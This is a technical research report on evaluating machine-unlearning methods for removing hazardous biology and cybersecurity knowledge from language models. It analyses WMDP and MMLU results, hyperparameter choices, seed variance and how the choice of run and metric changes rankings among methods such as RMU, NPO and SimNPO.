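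For tuning, a small forget set saves the work of collecting data but little computing time, because each run still needs the same number of steps. It may also leave the knowledge easier to restore by later fine-tuning, so small-set and full-set runs with equal WMDP scores aren't necessarily equivalent. The experiment provides the closest thing to a step curve on WMDP. Across the numbers of passes tried with RMU, biology accuracy fell towards chance as training continued, while MMLU stayed close to its level after full-set unlearning. This fits a method whose forget loss has a target, and is little evidence of how GA or NPO would behave.

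### Batch size, random seeds and differences that count

Quadrupling the batch size halves the random variation in each step's gradient. Under AdamW, this also increases how far the weights drift per step in the average direction. If a weight has an average gradient of 1, and gradients from batches of 4 vary around it with a standard deviation of 3, then √v̂ is about √(1² + 3²) = 3.2 and the weight drifts by about 0.32η per step. With batches of 16, the standard deviation is 1.5, √v̂ is about 1.8 and the drift is about 0.55η.

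In this invented case, the larger batch moves the weight about 1.75 times as far in the same number of steps. In the same number of passes over the data, it allows only a quarter as many steps, so the weight moves 44% as far. Changing the batch size therefore means searching over the learning rate again. On WMDP, batch sizes range from 1 in *EvoMU*, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, to 16 in the GA run by Yang and colleagues. Experiments on image models are little help in choosing between such small batch sizes. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026), for example, used batches of 5,000 images per GPU and an optimizer without momentum.

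The random seed determines the order of the texts and, in RMU, the direction of the target vector. Its influence can grow during a run. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeated unlearning on Qwen2.5-1.5B with four seeds. The confidence intervals for the probability of the forget texts were narrow for the first few steps, then steadily widened. Settings that require many steps may therefore give less repeatable results.

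Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, split the variance of a score into a part from training the original model and a part from unlearning it. In their image experiments, training the original model usually contributed more, and this variance can't be measured by repeating only the unlearning. Most WMDP experiments start from the same published copy of a model such as Zephyr-7B, so their repeated runs measure only the unlearning part. Retraining the starting model is feasible on TOFU, where it took about ten minutes for a 1B model, but on WMDP it would mean repeating pretraining.

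For unlearning runs that start from the same model, Lanyon and colleagues give the number needed for a 95% confidence interval of width W as (2 × 1.96 × σ/W)², where σ is the standard deviation between runs. If two methods vary equally and each is run once, their results have to differ by more than about 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.8σ, to be distinguishable at the 95% level. The next table applies these formulas to the 30-text runs by Pal and colleagues.

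| Zephyr-7B, 30 forget texts | σ on WMDP (points) | WMDP gap needed between single runs | Runs for WMDP accuracy to within ±1 point | MMLU gap needed between single runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, biology | 1.8 | 4.9 | 13 | 1.2 |
| NPO, biology | 1.2 | 3.4 | 6 | 1.6 |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 0.8 | 2.2 | 3 | 0.3 |
| NPO, cybersecurity | 4.2 | 11.6 | 67 | 1.2 |

These figures are rough because five runs give only a crude estimate of σ. Each run also drew a new subset of texts, which probably adds variation that a fixed forget set would not have. Still, a gap of two or three points on WMDP between single runs is weak evidence in most of these cases. MMLU scores usually vary less, but for NPO on biology with 60 texts their standard deviation was 2.85 points, so a convincing gap between single runs would be about 8 points. SimNPO's four-point MMLU lead over NPO on the same task would be weak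 evidence if it came from one run of each.

Combined scores can hide how small a difference is. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares methods on WMDP-Cyber by the harmonic mean of forgetting and MMLU accuracy. Its best combination scored 0.674, against 0.677 for the published RMU model. The sampling error of WMDP-Cyber accuracy is about one percentage point, and near these values a change of that size shifts the combined score by roughly 0.015, five times the gap between the two scores.

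Many papers still use one seed. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) lists this as a limitation and warns against treating resampled test questions as a substitute for repeated runs. Fan and colleagues used such resampling to compute the confidence intervals for their twelve methods, so the intervals cover the choice of questions but not the variation between runs. Some methods may be stable across seeds. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports a retain score of 0.794 with a standard deviation of only 0.008 over three seeds, but it tested diffusion language models on TOFU, and these models generate text differently from Zephyr-7B.

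Averaging over seeds also has a drawback, because a developer releases a single model. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) therefore judges every seed separately. One condition for passing is that perplexity (the exponential of the average prediction loss per token) rises by no more than 10% on both the retain texts and the test texts. A setting passes if all its seeds pass, fails if they all fail, and is otherwise inconclusive.

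## Retain weight, retain data and the loss of general capability

The retain weight α controls how strongly training penalises changes to the model's behaviour on the retain set. Raising it protects general knowledge, but a high α can also prevent forgetting because the model uses the same parameters to process hazardous and ordinary texts. The highest α that still allows forgetting depends on how differently the model represents the two kinds of text, and therefore on which texts the retain set contains.

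### A toy case

Suppose that unlearning shifts the model's activations on hazardous texts by a distance d, and that the forget loss is lowest when d equals c. If the model cannot distinguish hazardous texts from ordinary ones, both shift by d, and the total loss is

L = (d − c)² + α·d²

Setting the derivative, 2(d − c) + 2αd, to zero gives

d = c/(1 + α)

At α = 1, the activations move halfway to the target. At α = 1,200, the weight Li and colleagues chose for RMU on Zephyr-7B, the activations move less than a thousandth of the way, and the model forgets nothing.

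RMU does work at 1,200, so Zephyr-7B must separate the two kinds of text fairly well. To include this, let ordinary texts shift by only a fraction s of the distance that hazardous texts shift. The second term becomes α·s²·d², and the solution becomes

d = c/(1 + αs²)

The table gives the share of the distance c that hazardous texts cover.

| Overlap (s) | α = 1 | α = 100 | α = 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
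| 1 | 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 50% | 8% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 92% | 48% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 99% | 89% |

Forgetting drops to half when s = 1/√α, which is about 0.03 for a retain weight α of 1,200. The shift of the retained texts, s·d, is largest at the same point, where it equals c/(2√α), so quadrupling α halves the maximum shift.

That limit holds only for texts like those in the retain set. Suppose the retain set has an overlap of 0.01 and a student's virology notes, which are not in it, have an overlap of 0.8. At α = 1,200, the notes shift by 71% of c, and the loss does not penalise this. If the retain set consisted of such notes instead, hazardous texts would shift by only c/769. The toy case is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats s as fixed. A real model can learn changes that affect hazardous texts but not others, and a large α favours such changes.

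### What α multiplies

Three retain losses are common. The next-token loss is the ordinary training loss, computed on the retain texts. The KL divergence, Σ p₀·log(p₀/p), compares the current model's probabilities p for all possible next tokens with the original model's p₀. The third, used by RMU and similar methods, is the squared distance between the current and original models' activations.

The next-token loss and the KL divergence differ most at the start of unlearning. For a retained token whose probability was q₀ in the original model and is now q, the next-token loss raises the token's logit with strength 1 − q, and the KL divergence raises it with strength q₀ − q.

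| Current probability of a token that began at 0.3 | Push from next-token loss | Push from KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The next-token loss has a large gradient even before unlearning has done any damage, and that gradient hardly changes as damage accumulates. With a large α, the run is therefore mostly fine-tuning on the retain set, which can improve the model on that material. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) reports this effect on TOFU, where models unlearned with NPO ended with higher utility than the original model. The utility test included answers the models had trained on during unlearning. KL divergence and activation distance both start at zero and can only keep the model close to the original.

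The scale of an activation distance loss also depends on whether the code sums or averages the squared differences. For a Zephyr-7B activation, which has 4,096 components, summing gives a loss 4,096 times larger than averaging. In RMU this factor cancels if the code treats both losses the same way, because the forget loss is also a squared distance, but it doesn't cancel when the forget loss has a different form. SCRUB, one of the methods that Li and colleagues compared with RMU, combines a KL term with a next-token loss on Wikipedia text. This adds a second weight, for which they searched values from 10⁻⁴ to 10.

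### Weights for eight methods

Even with the same retain loss, an α that suits one forget loss does not suit another, as seen above with the token-weighted methods. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* gives all its WMDP loss weights for eight methods, each trained with the next-token loss on the retain set, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and an effective batch size of 16. The paper's λ multiplies the forget loss, so α = 1/λ.

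| Method | λ, on the forget loss | α, on the retain loss |
|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.01 | 100 |
| GA on nouns only | 0.01 | 100 |
| GA on named entities only | 0.02 | 50 |
| ETW | 0.03 | 33 |
| NPO, β = 0.5 | 0.10 | 10 |
| NPO applied token by token | 0.10 | 10 |
| WGA | 1 | 1 |
| SatImp | 11 | 0.09 |

The values span a factor of 1,100. They are the settings that produce equal damage to MMLU, not recommendations. Confusing the two conventions would be worse than choosing the wrong row, because someone who read GA's 0.01 as a retain weight would set that weight 10,000 times too low.

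The forgetting task matters as well. With β fixed at 0.5, the paper's best λ for NPO on TOFU ranged from 0.2 to 1,000 across three models and three sizes of forget set, which corresponds to α between 5 and 0.001. However, large changes in λ may make little difference once the forget gradient has become small. NPO's drift is logarithmic, so under plain gradient descent with no retain term, multiplying the forget loss by ten eventually lowers a text's log-probability by only another 4.6.

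Li and colleagues also chose very different retain weights for different models. For CUT, the precursor of RMU, they used α = 5,000 on Zephyr-7B and α = 7 on Yi-34B, with the same steering coefficient. Larger activation norms in one model can't explain this difference by themselves, since they would increase both of CUT's losses by the same factor.

### Wikipedia or biology papers

Li and colleagues prepared a retain set for each subject. For biology, they sampled PubMed papers from across the field, leaving out the forget papers and any that matched hazardous keywords. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub for terms such as "operating systems", "databases" and "web development". But they used neither set, because CUT worked better with the general articles in WikiText. They attribute this to the model relearning removed knowledge from retain texts too similar to the forget texts. They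 give no scores for this comparison, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

The toy case suggests a second reason, which is that a few overlapping retain texts are enough to block forgetting. If 1% of the retain set had an overlap of 0.8 and the rest 0.01, hazardous texts would cover only 11% of the distance at α = 1,200. α would have to fall to about 18 to restore the 89% reached with pure WikiText. A comparison that changes the retain set but keeps α fixed is therefore biased against the subject-specific set, and Li and colleagues don't say whether they searched α again for each set.

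They acknowledge that, with WikiText as the retain set, nothing in training distinguishes dangerous virology from textbook virology, and they encourage later researchers to use the subject-specific sets. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, combine the two approaches with a WMDP retain set that contains both benign academic texts and WikiText. They argue that neighbouring texts preserve local behaviour and general texts preserve overall utility. Their method limits interference differently from CUT, so its use of academic texts doesn't contradict the earlier finding.

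The forget set also mixes hazardous and harmless text. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) scored every sentence in WMDP's biology forget set by how much closer its meaning was to hazardous manipulation than to clinical work. At the threshold they used, only 40.5% of the sentences counted as hazardous. The scores depend on their choice of keywords, but they suggest that much of the text targeted by unlearning whole papers is harmless.

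### Subjects behind the MMLU average

The damage from these choices shows up in individual MMLU subjects. Li and colleagues chose virology and computer security, which are close to the hazardous material, and college biology and college computer science, which are less closely related. The table gives accuracy before and after removing hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge together.

| | Zephyr-7B, before | Zephyr-7B, CUT | Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | Yi-34B, before | Yi-34B, CUT |
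|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 65.5% | 29.3% | 43.4% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| WMDP-Cyber | 42.9% | 24.9% | 37.3% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| Virology | 52.4% | 22.9% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 27.7% |
| College biology | 65.3% | 64.6% | 53.5% | 88.2% | 81.9% |
| Computer security | 63.0% | 50.0% | 62.0% | 84.0% | 46.0% |
| College computer science | 50.0% | 47.0% | 49.0% | 67.0% | 52.0% |
| All of MMLU | 58.5% | 57.0% | 51.9% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

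CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU average by 1.5 points, and little of that loss came from virology. Virology has 166 of MMLU's about 14,000 questions, so the 29.5-point drop in its score lowered the average by only 0.35 points. Computer security has 100 questions, and its 13-point drop lowered the average by another 0.09. The remaining point or so must come from other subjects, most of them unrelated to weapons or hacking.

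SCRUB lowered virology and college biology scores by almost the same amount, about 12 points each, and removed much less of the hazardous knowledge than CUT, whose damage was at least concentrated near its target. An average score doesn't separate these two kinds of loss, and anyone who tunes α on MMLU alone has almost no reason to protect virology.

How much unlearning one subject damages another seems to depend on how closely the two are related. Li and colleagues also used CUT to remove ordinary academic subjects from Zephyr-7B. Removing physics lowered accuracy on physics from 38.8% to 22.2% but barely affected mathematics (34.6% to 33.5%). Removing economics lowered accuracy on econometrics by 9 points. Removing international and professional law lowered accuracy on jurisprudence, which was supposed to be retained, from 71.3% to 32.4%.

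### Biology compared with cybersecurity

Zephyr-7B starts 40.5 points above chance on WMDP-Bio but only 17.9 points above chance on WMDP-Cyber, so it has more measurable knowledge to remove in biology. If it finishes 3 points above chance on both benchmarks after unlearning, it has kept 7% of its original margin in biology and 17% in cybersecurity.

This partly explains why removing cybersecurity knowledge seems to reduce general capability less than removing biology knowledge. In the full-set runs by Pal and colleagues, NPO's total MMLU loss was almost four times as large for biology as for cybersecurity, but for each point taken off the WMDP score, MMLU fell by 0.16 points for biology and 0.13 for cybersecurity. With RMU, it fell by about 0.03 points for both subjects.

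Li and colleagues expect cybersecurity to be the harder case for a different reason. Most knowledge of how to attack a network is also useful for defending it, whereas some biological knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, has little defensive use. They conclude that unlearning is probably more useful as a safeguard for biology than for cybersecurity.

The results support this only in part. Yi-34B's scores fell by 38 points in computer security and 15 in college computer science, compared with 29 in virology and 6 in college biology. Zephyr-7B instead lost much more in virology than in computer security. Each computing subject has 100 questions, which gives a score a standard error of about 5 points, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence. CUT also alternated between the two forget sets in a single run, so it is hard to tell which set caused which losses.

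Harmless biology isn't clearly separate from hazardous biology either. Lee and colleagues compared the activations of Qwen2.5-14B models on WMDP-Bio and on MMLU's virology questions, after reducing the activations to the two directions of greatest variation. The region that contained 90% of the hazardous questions also contained 43% of the virology questions. The two sets may still be separable in the full 5,120 dimensions, but the overlap is consistent with the virology losses.

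Their method, token inoculation, restricts access to the knowledge instead of trying to remove it. They insert a special token before hazardous sentences during further pretraining, then teach the model to answer hazardous questions when the token is present and to refuse when it is absent. The company serving the model never supplies the token, so the protection depends on keeping the weights private, as it does with GUARD-IT.

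A comparison of token inoculation with unlearning plotted one point for each hyperparameter configuration on Qwen2.5-14B, with WMDP-Bio accuracy on one axis and utility on the other. Among the baselines, which included RMU, NPO and GA, settings that lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy further generally also reduced virology performance more. Token inoculation outperformed them all over the range it covered, and results were similar for cybersecurity. Part of its lead comes from refusals, which can push multiple-choice accuracy below chance (to 17.9% here).

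Open-ended questions avoid that problem. On these, RMU lowered accuracy from 42.7% to 8.4% for hazardous questions and from 34.3% to 24.7% for virology questions. NPO lowered it to 2.5% and 5.4%, respectively. Each result comes from a single run, but together they suggest that the multiple-choice format does not fully explain the damage to virology.

### Two facts about one person

If overlap is the cause, the hardest case should be two facts about the same subject. Shkabrii and colleagues built a test of this called bioS. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions about 1,024 fictitious people. Each person had one of eight occupations and one of eight university majors, so guessing would score 12.5% on either. They then tried to remove the occupations of 256 people while keeping their majors.

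RMU brought accuracy on occupations close to chance, but accuracy on majors fell from 99% to 19%. Searching over layers and the method's other settings did not fix this. Shkabrii and colleagues attribute the drop to RMU's shared target vector, which erases the differences between people as well as their occupations. A question about someone's major contains the same name, so its overlap, as defined in the toy case, is close to 1. Although the retain set included the majors, it couldn't compensate for an unsuitable forget loss.

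Their own method, PINT, kept majors at 97% and also brought occupations close to chance. It uses a measure of statistical dependence between the final-layer activation and the next token:

L_forget = (1/m²)·tr(KHLH)

Here m is the number of token positions, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Each entry of K is the similarity between the activations at two positions, the matching entry of L shows whether their next tokens are identical, and H centres the values. The loss is high when positions with the same next token also have similar activations, and it falls to zero when activations carry no information about the next token. Sending all activations to a single point, as RMU is designed to do, would bring the loss to zero, but so would many less destructive changes. The retain loss is the distance between current and original activations, and λ again weights the forget loss.

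The gap between 19% and 97% is large, but it comes from a 1B model, recently learned facts and a test designed by PINT's inventors. Hazardous and harmless facts about one virus share names in the same way, so RMU might have similar trouble with them. PINT also worked on the larger Llama-3-70B, where it lowered WMDP-Cyber from 53.0% to 27.6% and MMLU by only 0.2 points. But a 28-point fall on MMLU's computer security questions alone would produce that small loss.

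### Projecting updates away from retained knowledge

Projection methods restrict the update instead of penalizing retained activations. UUE, by Wang and colleagues, places a small matrix U after the feed-forward part of selected layers, so the output h becomes U·h. U starts as the identity matrix, so it initially leaves h unchanged.

1. The program collects the layer's outputs on the retain set as the columns of a matrix H_R.
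2. It finds the eigenvectors of H_R·H_Rᵀ. A large eigenvalue marks a direction that retained texts use heavily.
3. It keeps only directions with eigenvalues below a threshold γ and builds a matrix N that projects onto them.
4. It restricts the update to ΔU·N, which has little effect on retained activations.

Within those directions, UUE pushes each forget activation towards the opposite of an activation that would make the original answer more likely. The best update has an exact formula, so the basic version needs no learning rate or step count for U, though it still uses gradient descent to find the targets.

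γ replaces the retain weight. The total change to the retained activations is at most √γ times the size of the update, so a smaller γ protects them better but leaves fewer directions for forgetting. Because H_R·H_Rᵀ sums contributions from every retained token, doubling the retain set roughly doubles the matrix's eigenvalues. The same γ then permits fewer directions, so a value chosen for one retain set may not suit a larger one.

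Overlap limits projection just as it limits α. Suppose retained texts use only the first of two directions. The update can then act on the 0.6 component of a forget activation of (0.8, 0.6), but it cannot change an activation of (1, 0), which lies entirely in the retained direction. Adding benign biology papers to the retain set protects more biology knowledge, but it also leaves fewer directions in which the update can change hazardous biology knowledge.

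*Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* reports a loss of only 1.2 MMLU points after using its projection method to unlearn biology on WMDP. Because the baselines collapsed, comparing the method with them doesn't show how much the projection contributed. CUT and RMU lose about as little on Zephyr-7B without any projection. A virology score would better test whether the method separates dangerous knowledge from closely related knowledge.

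## How tuning and selection change comparisons between methods

Papers on unlearning usually compare methods in a table, with each method represented by a single model that the researchers picked from all their runs. The ranking therefore depends on how widely they searched each method's hyperparameters, how they picked the winner and what they measured, as well as on the methods themselves. On WMDP, results for the same method can differ more between two papers than results for two methods differ within one paper.

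### The first comparison on WMDP

Li and colleagues tested CUT, the precursor of RMU, on Zephyr-7B against three existing methods. LLMU combines gradient ascent with a loss that trains the model to give random answers. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to disagree with the original on forget texts and agree with it on retain texts. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) finds the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set and shrinks them.

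| Zephyr-7B | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench | Settings in the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 7.33 | – |
| LLMU | 59.5% | 38.2% | 45.2% | 1.00 | 36 |
| SCRUB | 45.2% | 38.4% | 53.7% | 7.09 | 18 to 24 |
| SSD | 55.2% | 34.0% | 41.5% | 5.48 | 36 |
| CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% | 7.20 | Up to 750 |

The last column counts the combinations of the search values listed in the paper's appendix. For LLMU, Li and colleagues tried four learning rates, three numbers of steps and three forget weights. For SCRUB, they tried six loss weights at three learning rates, plus a shorter schedule at the highest rate. For SSD, they tried six thresholds and six dampening constants. For CUT, they searched every layer from the third to the last, five run lengths from 10 to 1,000 updates, and five retain weights α from 1 to 10,000. The full CUT grid would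 have 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 settings, but the appendix doesn't specify whether they tried every combination. They must also have refined α further, because their final values of 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and 7 for Yi-34B are not on the listed grid.

The baselines also had disadvantages that searching these ranges could not fix. SCRUB and SSD come from image classification, and Li and colleagues had to adapt SSD's loss to text. For LLMU, they cut each training text to 200 characters, or about 30 words, and used batches of two. SCRUB used LLMU's remaining settings, which may have included LoRA adapters. These adapters usually need high learning rates, but the highest rate tried for SCRUB (10⁻⁵) was a tenth of the lowest tried for LLMU.

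Even so, CUT's lead is probably real. SCRUB, the best of the three baselines, scored 16 points higher than CUT on biology, where lower is better, and 3 points lower on MMLU. Li and colleagues also plotted results from the whole search, and CUT again reduced WMDP accuracy with the least damage to MMLU. But the three baselines' scores are poor estimates of what those methods can do, and Li and colleagues didn't test them on Yi-34B because they had done badly on Zephyr-7B.

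The paper reports two very different MT-Bench scores for SCRUB, 7.09 in the main table and 1.43 in a fuller appendix table. The appendix table also gives SCRUB 43.4% on WMDP biology and 51.9% on MMLU, both less than 2 points from the main table's results. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference in MT-Bench scores, but two different runs from the search could easily produce it. Someone who selected runs by WMDP and MMLU alone would have little reason to prefer the model that converses almost normally to the one that can barely converse at all.

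### The same method in different papers

Several later papers unlearned Zephyr-7B with GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO or RMU. The next table puts their results side by side.

| Method | Source | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | MMLU points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | Bao and colleagues | 33.7% | 45.3% | 13.2 |
| NPO | *Simplicity Prevails* | 26% | 44% | 15 |
| NPO | Pal and colleagues | 25.9% | 52.2% | 6.3 |
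| SimNPO | *Simplicity Prevails* | 26% | 48% | 11 |
| RMU | Pal and colleagues | 30.5% | 57.5% | 1.0 |
| RMU | Dang and colleagues | 28.8% | 56.8% | 1.3 |

*Simplicity Prevails*, the paper that introduced SimNPO, reports that SimNPO scores 4 points higher than NPO on MMLU. Pal and colleagues' NPO model has almost the same biology score as the NPO model in that paper, but its MMLU score is 8 points higher, which would put SimNPO 4 points behind. These results therefore don't establish whether SimNPO or NPO is better on WMDP.

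Both papers used the same two tests and started from nearly the same scores, so different metrics can't explain the gap. Sampling error on MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions is about 0.4 points. Chance differences between runs might account for part of the gap, since one set of NPO runs by Pal and colleagues had a standard deviation of 2.85 points on MMLU. The rest must come from settings, training data or code. Pal and colleagues used a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁶ for 140 steps, while *Simplicity Prevails* used 125 steps and a retain weight of 5, with β chosen by search. No published run changes only one of these, so nobody can tell how much of the 8-point gap each one caused.

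Two papers can also use the same method name for code that computes different losses. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing software implemented NPO with one formulation for TOFU and another for MUSE.

RMU's advantage in utility is more stable. Its two MMLU results are within a point of each other, even though Dang and colleagues removed both biology and cybersecurity knowledge and Pal and colleagues, in this run, removed only biology. RMU also beat NPO on two other models in the benchmark study by Fan and colleagues. On Llama-3-8B, NPO scored 28% on WMDP and 46% on MMLU, while RMU scored 27% and 60%. The MMLU gap was smaller on Qwen2.5-14B, where NPO scored 36% on WMDP and 72% on MMLU, and RMU scored 32% and 76%. A difference that several groups find on several models is much better evidence than a larger difference in one table. GradDiff's single row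 is weaker evidence, especially as Bao and colleagues ran it at one setting, with equal weights on the two losses.

### Choosing one run out of 27

Even with a fixed set of runs, the selection rule can change which method wins. A developer choosing among the biology runs by Pal and colleagues might want the highest MMLU score among models at or below a WMDP ceiling. With a ceiling of 31%, the developer would choose RMU, which scores 30.5% on WMDP and 57.5% on MMLU. With a ceiling of 30%, the RMU run no longer qualifies, and the developer would choose NPO, which scores 25.9% on WMDP and 52.2% on MMLU. This one-point difference in the ceiling is smaller than the sampling error of a WMDP-Bio score.

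Dorna and colleagues' software library, OpenUnlearning, runs nine unlearning methods on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP with shared code. They compared methods only on TOFU, where the task was to make Llama-3.2-1B forget 10% of the benchmark's fictional authors. They gave each of eight methods 27 tuning trials, then chose among the trials using two kinds of score, one for how much of the forget set the model retained and one for its utility.

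For the final ranking, they added a third kind of score, privacy, based on four membership inference tests. These tests use a model's confidence to infer whether a text was in its training data. They left privacy out of the tuning because the tests require unseen texts of exactly the same kind and a model retrained without the forget set, which a developer would not normally have.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility, so it is low whenever any of the three is low. The last column of the next table shows the overall score recalculated from the published scores with privacy left out.

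| TOFU, Llama-3.2-1B | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
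| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

(UNDIAL trains the model towards its own original predictions with the forget tokens made less likely. AltPO trains it to prefer invented alternative answers, and the two Idk methods train it to answer "I don't know".)

When privacy is left out of the ranking, GradDiff moves from last place to first and SimNPO drops from first to sixth. This is because a model can do badly on the privacy tests by forgetting too much. If it assigns the forgotten answers a much lower probability than a model that never saw them would, the tests can identify those answers by their low probability. A model retrained without the forget set scores only 0.31 on forgetting, very close to SimNPO's 0.32 and far below GradDiff's 0.97.

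The metrics used to select trials did not measure this overshoot, but the final score penalized it. One of NPO's other 26 trials might have ranked far higher if it had forgotten less. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that how they choose a trial can significantly affect the ranking, that different ranking schemes produce very different orders, and that researchers have not agreed on which metrics to use for selection and which for the final evaluation. Their tests of the metrics are another reason for caution. They checked whether twelve metrics stay reliable after an unlearned model is compressed or retrained on the forgotten material, and the four membership inference tests scored lowest, between 0.48 and 0.57 out of 1.

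The ranking shouldn't be applied to WMDP, where there is no retrained model to match and the aim is to remove a capability rather than hide which texts the model learned from. On WMDP, a model can forget more than a retrained model would without harm, as long as it keeps its general knowledge.

### When the metric changes the conclusion

Fan and colleagues compared twelve methods on WMDP-Bio, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and several tests beyond multiple choice. They sort the methods into three families:

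- Divergence-driven methods push the model's predictions on forget texts away from the original ones. They include GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and two variants of NPO designed to resist relearning.
- Representation misalignment methods disturb internal activations. They include RMU, two extensions of it (RMU+LAT and TAR) and representation rerouting (RR), which reduces the similarity between the new activations and the original ones.
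- Rejection-based methods train the model to decline. They are DPO with refusals as the preferred answers, IDK+AP, which trains refusals alongside normal answers to other questions, and ELM, which imitates the original model when prompted to act as a novice.

To measure forgetting without answer options, they let the model write a short answer and use a second language model to judge whether it implies the correct one. The entailment score is the share of questions for which it does, and it should be low after unlearning. To measure utility, they also use GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions.

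The original model had an entailment score of 0.70. The five divergence-driven methods lowered it to between 0.00 and 0.03. RMU, RR and RMU+LAT lowered it to between 0.16 and 0.21, TAR to zero, DPO to 0.24 and ELM to 0.38. Scoring with a larger judge or with GPT-4o-mini gave much the same pattern. NPO produces more forgetting than RMU by this measure, but the two are equal on multiple choice.

But a model that can't write a sentence also gets an entailment score of zero. When asked about the risks of synthesising a viral genome, the NPO model just repeated a meaningless string. Fan and colleagues found in the logits that NPO had pushed all four answer letters down to similarly low values, while RMU had changed their order and left the rest of the profile closer to the original. NPO's low entailment score is therefore partly a sign of damage. Their results on Qwen2.5-14B show that multiple-choice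 tests can miss a lot of damage.

| Qwen2.5-14B after unlearning | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, multiple choice (lower is better) | 36% | 32% |
| WMDP, entailment score (lower is better) | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| MMLU | 72% | 76% |
| MathQA (multiple-choice mathematics) | 51% | 53% |
| GSM8K (written mathematics) | 0% | 90% |
| IFEval | 14% | 45% |

The NPO model still answers half of the multiple-choice MathQA questions correctly, but it solves none of the GSM8K problems, which require a written answer. Anyone who tuned NPO on WMDP and MMLU would have accepted this model.

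DPO's ranking also depends on the benchmark. It has no clear advantage over the divergence-driven methods on MMLU, and rejection-based methods, including DPO, cause less forgetting than the others on WMDP's multiple-choice questions. However, DPO stays comparable to the original model on GSM8K and IFEval. Its suitability therefore depends on whether the developer cares more about knowledge measured by multiple-choice questions or about the model's ability to generate text.

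Two of the study's claims do not fit its own results well. It describes NPO's multiple-choice utility as comparable to that of representation-based methods, but their MMLU scores on Llama-3-8B differ by 14 points. It also calls DPO the best rejection-based method on open answers, but IDK+AP has the lower entailment score (0.07 versus 0.24).

Fan and colleagues rank the methods on forgetting and utility, each measured in multiple-choice and open-ended form, then average the four ranks to get an overall ranking. RMU comes first, but averaging ranks ignores the size of each difference. Six methods have entailment scores between 0.00 and 0.03, and the order among them could affect the final ranking as much as a drop in GSM8K accuracy from 90% to zero.

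The search ranges may also have hurt the divergence-driven family. Fan and colleagues chose the retain weight α between 1 and 5 for every method. In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, which used a smaller model, NPO needed a weight of 10 and GA needed 100 to match the MMLU loss of methods that needed 1 or less. If Llama-3-8B behaves similarly, a ceiling of 5 would be too low for NPO and GradDiff, and poor tuning would explain some of their collapse. However, Fan and colleagues also traced the trade-off between forgetting and utility for the best method in each family by varying one coefficient. Where utility stayed reasonably high, RMU forgot more than SimNPO, and SimNPO reached stronger forgetting only with a larger loss of utility. This makes it less likely that poor tuning alone explains SimNPO's weaker results.

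A method may also rank low because its training recipe needs improvement. IDK+AP ranked last overall because of its low utility. When Fan and colleagues trained with DPO for a few epochs before switching to IDK+AP, the model kept more utility and still forgot the targeted material.

### Comparing whole frontiers

Shkabrii and colleagues avoid choosing a single run. They tested seven methods on eight tasks, with about 2,400 settings in total, which took roughly 2,000 hours on H100 GPUs. The methods are GA, GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, UNDIAL, RMU and their own method, PINT. The tasks are three sizes of forget set in TOFU, two collections of texts in MUSE, WMDP-Bio, WMDP-Cyber and a test with poisoned training data. On each task, all the methods use the same model, data, optimizer, batch size, number of steps and random seed.

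For each method they compute the area under its trade-off frontier. On WMDP, let a be the accuracy on hazardous questions after unlearning and m the accuracy on MMLU, with a₀ and m₀ the values before, all in per cent. Forgetting and utility are then

F = (a₀ − a)/(a₀ − 25)

U = (m − 25)/(m₀ − 25)

Values of F and U above 1 count as 1. For every level of F, the frontier gives the highest U among the runs that forget at least that much. The area under the frontier is 1 if some run reaches chance level on WMDP without lowering its MMLU score, and 0 if no run forgets anything.

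The invented runs from the start of this report show how the area behaves. The model began at 64% on WMDP-Bio and 58% on MMLU. Run A (56% and 57%) has F = 0.21 and U = 0.97, and Run B (27% and 44%) has F = 0.95 and U = 0.58. The frontier is a staircase with two steps, and its area is

0.21 × 0.97 + (0.95 − 0.21) × 0.58 ≈ 0.63

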